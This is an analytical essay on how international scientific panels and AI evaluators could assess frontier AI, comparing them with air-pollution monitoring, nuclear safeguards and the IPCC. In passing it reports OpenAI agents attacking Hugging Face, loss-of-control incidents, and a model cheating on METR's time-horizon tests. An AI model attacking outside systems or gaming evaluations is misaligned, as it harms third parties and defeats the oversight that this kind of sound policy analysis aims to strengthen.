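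The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, is meant to help the European Commission enforce the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 experts, with at least four-fifths from the EU and its close partners Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and appointed the members almost a year later.

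The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, the law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A majority of the panel, at least 31 of its 60 members, must vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to close the alert without acting or use the Commission's powers to question the provider, test the model or demand changes.

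Unlike the other two panels, the panel has a legal route to seek private evidence. If a third of its members support the request, the expert leading a task can ask the AI Office to request documents from a provider. If the office agrees, only that expert and up to two colleagues on the task may read them. This protects trade secrets, but if the documents pointed to a serious danger, the other 57 members would presumably have to rely largely on their colleagues' account when voting on an alert.

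The panel has started cautiously. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the autumn requests about loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November 2026, its members met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no alert.

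The three AI panels are less separate than their founding documents suggest. Bengio led the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is on the European Commission's list of members for the EU panel. His experience probably helps them avoid duplicate work. But if all three reach the same conclusion, that is weaker evidence than if three unconnected groups had reached it.

### Shared measurement of air pollution

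Two older institutions are closer to AI evaluators than the IPCC is because they do some of the measuring themselves. One, the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP), began in the 1970s, when Scandinavian lakes were becoming acidic and scientists suspected pollution from other countries. It now works under a 1979 UN convention on cross-border air pollution.

EMEP combines three kinds of evidence. Each government reports its country's emissions every year. Monitoring stations across Europe measure the pollutants in the air and rain, using common methods that a centre in Norway checks. Scientists then feed the reported emissions and weather data into a shared computer model, which calculates where the pollution should have gone. In simplified form, the pollution that reaches country i is

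d_i = b_i + Σ_j (a_ij × E_j)

where E_j is the amount country j emits, a_ij is the share of it that lands in country i, and b_i is pollution from natural or distant sources. If country j emits 100 units of sulphur and the model gives a share of 0.05, country i receives 5 units from it.

If the sulphur measured at the stations is repeatedly higher than the model's prediction, a country may have under-reported its emissions, the model may be wrong or an instrument may be faulty. Data from other stations and years help to distinguish these explanations.

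An AI equivalent of EMEP, the European air pollution monitoring programme, would use common methods to compare developers' own test results with those of outside evaluators. Part of this already exists, since institutes in several countries use AISI's Inspect software. But a Norwegian station can measure pollution from Britain without Britain's permission, because the wind carries it across the border. Outsiders have no such evidence about a model kept inside a company unless it escapes or attacks someone, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face. They can monitor open-weight models without the developer's permission, but they need the developer's help with unreleased ones.

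### Inspection in nuclear safeguards

Charnock and colleagues cite international nuclear safeguards as one precedent for placing AI evaluators on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation within the UN system, uses these safeguards to check that countries do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept these checks.

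A country first declares its nuclear material and facilities and keeps accounts of every gain and loss. IAEA inspectors then visit. They examine the records, count and weigh items, take samples, and install seals and cameras that would reveal interference between visits. For each site they compare what should be there with what is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

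Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships out 15 kg and has 104 kg at the end. One kilogram is unaccounted for, and inspectors must judge whether measurement error could explain this or someone has taken it. The agency uses 8 kg as the approximate amount of plutonium from which a country might make a bomb.

A country's nuclear material accounts cannot reveal a plant that it never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, it became clear that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that adopt it provide more information and let inspectors visit other locations at short notice and take surface samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

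An AI evaluator faces the same limit if it sees only the models a company chooses to show. To address this, the "AAL-3" audit described by Brundage and colleagues would look for undisclosed training runs. But AI has no equivalent of the plutonium balance. Someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original intact, and a small change in prompts or tools can make the same model much more dangerous. Computing power is easier to count, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could therefore adapt nuclear methods to check how much computing a company used, but they would still have to test what the resulting model can do.

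### How the arrangements compare

| Body | Source of evidence | Control over access | Role of governments | Speed | Geographic reach | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Published research | Mostly open; reviewers can request unpublished sources | Set the scope, nominate authors, approve summaries | Years | Global | Reports, drafts and review comments |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research and company documents | Developers decide what private evidence becomes public | Commissioned it and advise on it | About yearly, with shorter updates | About 30 countries at first | Full report |
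| UN panel on AI | Published research and expert judgement | Developers decide what private evidence becomes public | Appointed the members | Yearly, plus thematic briefs | Global | Full report |
| EU scientific panel | Members' expertise, research and some provider documents | AI Office decides whether to request documents | Commission appoints members and acts on alerts | Two weeks to process a complete alert | Models on the EU market | Opinions, except confidential parts |
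| EMEP | Emissions reports, monitoring stations, shared models | States report emissions; stations need no consent from polluters abroad | Run stations, report data and pay for the centres | Yearly | Mainly Europe | Data, models and reports |
| Nuclear safeguards | States' declarations and inspectors' measurements | Legal agreement with each state | Submit to inspection and govern the agency | Regular visits, some at short notice | Nearly global | Overall conclusions; details are confidential |
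| AI evaluators | Their own tests and some company records | Developers for unreleased models; nobody for open weights | Range from none to running the institute | Days to a few months | Mostly American and Chinese models | From full reports to nothing |

Unlike the two measuring programmes, most AI evaluators still depend on an invitation that the developer can withdraw at any time. The EU has legal powers that would change this, but so far it has mainly used them to ask questions.

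### Open literature and private evidence

Climate and AI assessments differ mainly in their evidence. The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science cited more than 14,000 publications. Several independent groups calculate the Earth's average temperature from weather records that other scientists can download, so comparing their results usually reveals a mistake by any one group. By contrast, only one outside study has examined research speed at Anthropic, and the company removed most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative.

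That study would have trouble meeting the IPCC's rules. IPCC authors may cite unpublished material only if reviewers can examine it, so the authors could use METR's public report but could rely on the private version only if Anthropic let reviewers read it. An AI panel under the same rules would have to leave out some of the most important evidence in its field, or loosen them and ask readers to trust documents they cannot see.

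The evidence also ages at very different speeds. The Earth has recently been warming by roughly 0.2 to 0.3°C a decade, so a two-year delay changes the average temperature by about 0.05°C. The UN panel reports that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If a capability doubles every d months, a result that is t months old understates the latest level by a factor of

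2^(t/d)

With t = 24, the length of the IPCC's process for its cities report, the factor is between about 11 and 64. Authors would update their text during the process. But the IPCC also planned just over three months between the start of the final government review and approval, and even in three months the factor would be between 1.3 and 1.7.

Publishing more often would not give a panel access to results that developers keep private. The United Nations report states that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It adds that without rigorous independent assessment, confidence in a model's safety depends largely on the developer's "goodwill".

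### From a METR test to the panels' reports

METR's work on time horizons illustrates how much panels depend on evaluators. METR asked skilled people to complete software tasks and recorded how long they took. It then gave the same tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve to the results. In a simplified version, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

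Here k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length t at which the agent succeeds half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the task must be shorter. In August 2025, METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and roughly 25 minutes for 80%.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 summarized measurements of this kind for policymakers, stating that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" corresponds to METR's measure at an 80% success rate. At a 50% success rate, the figure would have been several times longer.

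By July, the UN panel was citing "one study" for its doubling time of four to seven months. The study was presumably METR's, since the panel's reference list includes METR's time-horizon page. The panel said that if this rate continued, agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. This conclusion went to policymakers in 193 countries and rested heavily on the work of one small nonprofit.

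The panels kept some of METR's caveats, such as the restriction to software tasks. Others are harder to fit into a summary. For example, METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much depending on how it treated cheating that it considered none of them robust. The method behind the panel's trend was therefore already failing to produce robust estimates for one of the newest models when the panel published.

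Repetition can also make a result look better confirmed than it is. Suppose a measurement has a 20% chance of being seriously wrong. If two panels cite it, the chance is still 20%. If three teams had each measured the same thing with a 20% chance of serious error, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only 0.8%. A panel could state how many separate measurements support each finding, as well as how many publications mention it.

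Panels depend on evaluators for facts about hidden behaviour too. The UN report discusses probes that might detect whether a model is being honest, but notes that outsiders can check such tools on closed models only if trusted evaluators get deeper access. Until then, a panel discussing these probes must either rely on the companies' own results or describe the question as open.

### Should one body do both jobs?

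The EU combines model evaluation and scientific assessment in a limited way. The Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel to evaluate a model on its behalf, with the access the AI Act provides. An expert who knows the literature could test a doubtful claim instead of waiting for someone else to publish. But the same expert might later have to advise on an alert about that model, and would have a reason to defend the earlier result. The regulation therefore requires the Commission to remove the expert from any current panel task that the evaluation could prejudice.

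That rule addresses the conflict between two tasks but not the small size of the field. The panel's members include Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Hjalmar Wijk, lead author of a METR benchmark that the UN report also cites. They are well qualified, and such a panel should include people who have tested frontier models. But they may be asked to judge evidence from their own organisations or those of close colleagues, so the panel should also have members who would question how evaluators work.

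In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed a more ambitious approach, an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI projects. It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether companies met safety standards. Such an agency could see private evidence in every participating country, but governments would have to agree on what it inspects, and the standards it would enforce mostly do not exist. Minkara traces the scientific panel to a recommendation by a UN advisory body. In 2024, that body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage.

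A merged body would also lose a useful check. The IPCC can criticise any climate study because it does not conduct the studies itself. If one organisation tested models, weighed the evidence and advised governments, a mistake in its tests could carry through to its advice without anyone outside noticing. The pressure to keep developers cooperative would also affect how it weighed the evidence.

The UN panel suggests a weaker link, a continuing UN forum where developers, governments and scientists would discuss the evidence. The forum would include countries that now have little contact with frontier companies, but it would not give anyone the right to see a model or a test record. The panel is itself a UN body, so it has some interest in proposing a UN forum.

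EMEP is a better pattern for the near future because it separates measurement from interpretation and makes the measurements comparable. Evaluators could submit each result to the panels in a common format, stating the model version, the access they had, the computing budget, the number of attempts and whether the developer removed anything important. The quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend for embedded assessments would be a good source. Panels could then publish short updates several times a year and reserve the slower, fully reviewed reports for questions whose answers change less quickly, such as which evaluation methods work.

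Panels would also need a way to handle redacted evidence. A few members could read the unredacted version under the evaluator's confidentiality terms and publish their view of whether it supports the conclusion. The EU panel's rules for reading provider documents already follow this approach. For METR's study of Anthropic, this would give the public a second expert opinion without revealing the details to rivals. Anthropic would have to agree to it, or a government would have to require it.

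## How can a scientific body stay credible when international talks stall?

Governments could give the panels more evidence, for example by requiring developers to report test results in a common format. A worldwide rule would need an agreement between governments, and by early December 2026 they had produced many declarations on AI but hardly any obligations. Panels and evaluators therefore have to plan for years of talks without agreement.

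### Where the talks stand

During the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The first AI summit was held at Bletchley Park in 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks. Companies made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement in Paris in February 2025, but both endorsed a broad, non-binding declaration in New Delhi a year later. Switzerland will host the next summit and the United Arab Emirates the one in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Swiss summit is set for 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host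 Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The Swiss government has left out a meeting of heads of state and government to save money, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. The people with the most power to make a deal may therefore not attend.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes general calls for cooperation rather than specific commitments. Komaitis (2026) writes in *The Internet Had a North Star* that American and Chinese representatives attended but were reluctant to make multilateral commitments. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the General Assembly's president, Annalena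 Baerbock, said that week that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible" to find. The second meeting is due in New York in May 2027, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

The United States objects to the UN having this role. Before voting against the UN panel in February 2026, its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). AP (2026) reported that she also refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. *Time* reported the same month that the United States had declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The report still appeared, with contributions from over 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations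 (International AI Safety Report, 2026).

The United States has continued to discuss AI with other governments. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it began a dialogue with China in September. Its Treasury secretary attended a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

That meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to put non-sensitive evaluation results in a public repository, and developers promised to help qualified independent experts evaluate their systems. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Macron later said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. The French safety group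 CeSIA objects that the text lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His technology envoy had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

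Leaders and companies have issued other texts outside the UN. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* mentions a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" from Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that in early December, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed ten principles drafted by a British foundation.

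None of these texts gives an evaluator a legal right to see a model or requires a government to respond to a panel's findings. The talks have therefore stalled on binding obligations, while meetings, voluntary pledges and scientific work have continued.

### Credible, relevant and legitimate

A widely cited account of why some scientific work influences decisions comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*. They argue that scientific information is more likely to have an effect when its users see it as having three qualities:

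- Credibility: the evidence and arguments are scientifically sound.
- Relevance, which they call "salience": the information answers a question that decision-makers face, in time for them to use it.
- Legitimacy: the process was fair, unbiased and respectful of people's different values and interests.

Improving one quality of a scientific panel can weaken another. If a panel adds members whom governments trust, more governments may consider it legitimate, but some scientists may consider it less credible. If it spends another year checking its evidence, its report may be more credible but arrive after the decision it was meant to inform.

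Cash and colleagues based this framework on a comparison of case studies, including air pollution in Europe, El Niño forecasts and groundwater under the American Great Plains. The framework plausibly explains those cases, but the comparison does not test it statistically. Researchers who know which efforts succeeded may also rate those efforts as more credible and fair. European air pollution is one of the three cases below, and because the framework is partly based on that case, the case illustrates the framework more than it tests it.

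Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the same tension in AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence.

Audiences also differ on what is relevant. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). A report on loss of control might therefore seem relevant to researchers but much less relevant to a ministry without AI specialists.

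### Arctic monitoring without Russia

The Arctic Council is a forum of the eight Arctic states. On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia, then the council's chair, invaded Ukraine, the other seven paused their participation. In June 2022 the seven resumed projects that did not involve Russia. Norway took over the chair in May 2023, and in early 2024 all eight agreed that the working groups could meet again online.

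One of these groups, the Arctic Monitoring and Assessment Programme (AMAP), tracks pollution and climate change. It dates from 1991, five years before the council, and has its own secretariat in Norway. National research programmes do most of the measuring, so scientists in seven countries could keep collecting data while the diplomats were not meeting. AMAP also kept publishing reports, including a 2024 update on Arctic climate change.

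Arctic research continued, but with a large gap. In *Towards an Increasingly Biased View on Arctic Change*, López-Blanco and colleagues (2024) examined how well a large network of research stations represents the Arctic with and without its Russian members. Without them, some biases were as large as the changes scientists expect from global warming by the end of the century.

More stations elsewhere would not correct this kind of error. Suppose the missing region makes up a share w of the whole, its average is m_out, and the average everywhere else is m_in. If scientists report m_in as the overall average, the error is

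w × (m_in − m_out)

If the missing region covers 40% of the area and warms by 0.9°C a decade, while the rest warms by 0.7°C, scientists would report 0.7°C when the true average is 0.78°C. Extra Canadian stations would make the 0.7°C figure more precise but would not correct the error.

An AI body could lose a larger share of its evidence, because American companies develop most of the leading closed models and open-weight models could not replace them. If that happens, the body should name the missing models and not present the rest as the whole field.

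### Air pollution science across the Cold War

The European air pollution programme, EMEP, started in 1977 with members on both sides of the Iron Curtain. In November 1979, the United States, the Soviet Union and most European countries signed the convention under which it now works. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the following month, and relations between the two blocs became much worse. The scientific programme still grew. In 1984 its members agreed on a protocol for long-term funding, and in 1985 twenty-one countries signed another that required a 30% cut in sulphur pollution by 1993.

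Having modelling centres in both Oslo and Moscow helped the programme, because neither bloc had to rely entirely on the other's calculations. The programme also kept the Soviet Union in by accepting less complete information. The Soviet Union was reluctant to reveal details of its emissions, so the 1985 protocol let countries cut either their total emissions or the amount that crossed their borders.

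Scientific organisations from East and West founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, in 1972. In the early 1980s the US government ended its support, and the National Academy of Sciences gave up the American membership. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the membership with private money. The institute survived and built RAINS, a computer model that estimates which emission cuts would protect the environment at the lowest cost. Negotiators from Eastern and Western Europe used RAINS to prepare the stricter 1994 sulphur protocol.

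The countries in the 1985 protocol cut their sulphur emissions by more than half between 1980 and 1993. The science helped them agree on targets, but emissions also fell because power stations were changing fuels and heavy industry in Eastern Europe collapsed after 1989.

The politics were also easier than they are for AI. Soviet leaders wanted a visible example of cooperation with the West, and sulphur measurements had little commercial value. The case is good evidence that scientists can keep a shared programme going between hostile governments, but weaker evidence that such governments would share information about a technology that both consider decisive for their economies and armed forces.

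### The IPCC's timetable and the American withdrawal

The IPCC began its current round of reports, the seventh, in July 2023. Many European and climate-vulnerable countries wanted the main volumes ready for 2028, when governments are due to review their progress under the Paris climate agreement. Others, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, wanted more time, partly so that researchers in developing countries could contribute more. Four sessions between January 2024 and October 2025 ended without a full timetable. The IPCC makes such decisions by consensus, so a few governments can delay them.

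The United States withdrew from the IPCC in stages. In February 2025 the government kept its delegation away from a session in China, and NASA ended a contract for staff who supported the volume on cutting emissions. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC.

The writing went ahead. In August 2025 the IPCC announced 664 authors from 111 countries, and they held their first meeting near Paris that December. American universities and scientific societies had formed an alliance to nominate American researchers when the government stopped doing so. The alliance could do this because the IPCC also accepts nominations from observer organisations.

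The IPCC therefore lost money, staff and political support because of the withdrawal, but it kept its access to American scientists. The dispute over dates may do more harm, because even an excellent report cannot inform a review that has already ended. It is too early to judge the effect on the reports' credibility.

### What a body can do before a crisis

These cases suggest several precautions, which an AI panel and an evaluator would apply differently.

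| Precaution | For an AI panel | For an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed publication schedule | Put the dates in the founding mandate, where one government cannot reopen them | Announce a deadline at the start, and publish then with any disputed passages removed and marked |
| Secretariat and funds not tied to one government | Limit the share that any government pays | Hold reserves and limit the share from any donor or group of related donors |
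| Authors chosen by open criteria | Accept nominations from scientific academies and explain the final choice | Publish the team's qualifications, past employers and job talks |
| Published methods and data | Release sources, drafts and review comments | Release prompts, scores and transcripts, apart from secret test questions and dangerous details |
| Recorded dissent | Let members add a signed minority view | Report the range of estimates within the team |
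| Prompt correction | Keep a dated public log of errors | Do the same, and alert the panels that cited the result |
| Several audiences | Write separate short briefs for regulators, parliaments and cyber defenders | Give practical warnings to those at risk, as well as to the developer |

A fixed schedule would address the IPCC's present difficulty. The first two editions of the International AI Safety Report each came out about two weeks before a summit, but the Geneva summit will be 16 months after the one in New Delhi. If the next edition waits for it, much of the evidence could be out of date. The report's writers have said the field moves "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

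The UN panel has already tried a shorter report between its main ones. It published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel separated what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that leaders could read it while they were in New York. Releasing it unedited was sensible, provided that the panel corrects any errors as quickly.

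Funding matters most when one payer leaves. If that payer covered a share s of the budget, the others have to raise their contributions by

s / (1 − s)

to fill the gap. After losing a payer with a 20% share, the others need to pay 25% more, which is manageable. With an 80% share, they would have to pay five times as much as before. The International AI Safety Report is exposed in this way, because the British government commissioned it and houses its secretariat inside AISI. EMEP's funding protocol, which divided costs among its members, would be a better model. A government institute such as AISI cannot copy this without ceasing to be a national body.

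Open selection does not win over every government. UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 seats on the UN panel, yet the United States called the process non-transparent, and Ukraine abstained in the vote because it objected to a Russian member. No procedure will satisfy a government that opposes the panel's existence, but publishing every member's interests could persuade others. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic. The allegation comes from one news outlet and does not show that the ties changed any finding. Full disclosure would let readers judge such ties for themselves.

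The repository promised in the Paris Call could give panels and independent researchers comparable results, but the promise covers only "non-sensitive" results. If developers decide what is sensitive, the repository could leave out the most worrying findings. It should therefore list every evaluation, even when the results are withheld, and name who withheld them.

Recorded dissent is especially useful when politics divides the members, as it could on the UN panel, which includes two American and two Chinese experts. A member who disagrees with a finding can make a stronger point by signing an explanation than by quietly getting its wording weakened, and the majority can still publish what it believes. But a dissent can give a government an excuse to ignore the finding, so the panel should state how many members support each view and what evidence they rely on.

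A scientific body can lose credibility by correcting even a small mistake too slowly. The IPCC published a false claim about Himalayan glaciers in 2007 and acknowledged the error in January 2010, after critics had made it a news story. The error did not affect the report's main conclusions, but it gave opponents an easy example of carelessness. If an AI panel took more than two years to correct a result, hardly anyone would still be using the models it described.

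A scientific body with several audiences can remain useful when one of them stops using its work. AMAP's work on mercury, for example, also serves the global Minamata Convention on mercury pollution, which does not depend on the Arctic Council. An AI panel could similarly serve national cyber security teams. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six, according to HeadTopics. Countries with so few specialists could use a clear warning about AI-assisted attacks whether or not the great powers reach an agreement. A single document for every audience would be long and vague, so short separate briefs are better.

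### Could such a body be accurate and ignored?

These precautions protect the quality of a body's work, but governments might ignore it anyway. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that credibility alone is not enough. If the most powerful government rejects a panel, the panel's reports may be correct but have little effect.

Britain's response to acid rain shows that a government's refusal to act can be temporary. Britain was one of Western Europe's largest sources of sulphur, and its government refused to sign the 1985 protocol, partly because it questioned the science. Researchers kept measuring, and in 1986 the government agreed to fit sulphur-removal equipment at some coal-fired power stations. In 1988 it accepted a European law that required a 60% cut in sulphur emissions from large plants by 2003. Pressure from neighbours and the European Community also mattered, but the shared evidence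 was already available when the government became willing to act.

That is only partly reassuring for AI, where a warning may no longer be useful after several years of waiting. The UN panel has warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

An AI body therefore needs someone who has promised in advance to respond to its findings. The EU's AI Office already has two weeks to decide what to do with an alert from its own scientific panel. Governments that signed the Paris Call could promise to reply publicly to serious findings within 30 days, even if only to disagree. Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in a market. That would give the principles force, but for now it is a proposal.

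### Should a body soften its findings to keep its members?

A scientific body that fears being ignored may be tempted to soften its findings to keep a powerful government or company involved. If it does, it risks losing its usefulness, because readers can no longer tell whether a mild conclusion reflects the evidence or a negotiation. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged a similar pressure in their report on the Hugging Face attack.

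Some concessions avoid this damage. The Soviet Union got an easier way to report and reduce its pollution, but the monitoring stations still measured what reached other countries. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so it is less directly useful to ministers, but its findings are unaffected. A body can reasonably negotiate over where it meets, its timetable for future work and whether it recommends policies, but it should not negotiate over the results it already has, its confidence in them or its description of what is missing.

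How much a body risks by refusing to soften a finding depends on where its evidence comes from. The International AI Safety Report lost American backing in 2026 but could still draw on American research, so it lost political support but hardly any evidence. METR would lose much more evidence if Anthropic ended its access, because the company's unreleased models and internal records aren't public. Evaluators that rely on developers for access are therefore under more pressure to soften their findings than panels that review published research.

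A panel can use this freedom to support evaluators. If an evaluator reports that a company refused access or removed important evidence, the panel can repeat this in its own report, name the company and place less confidence in reassuring findings about that company's models. The company could punish the evaluator by withdrawing its invitation, but it has little to withhold from a panel that works mainly from published sources.
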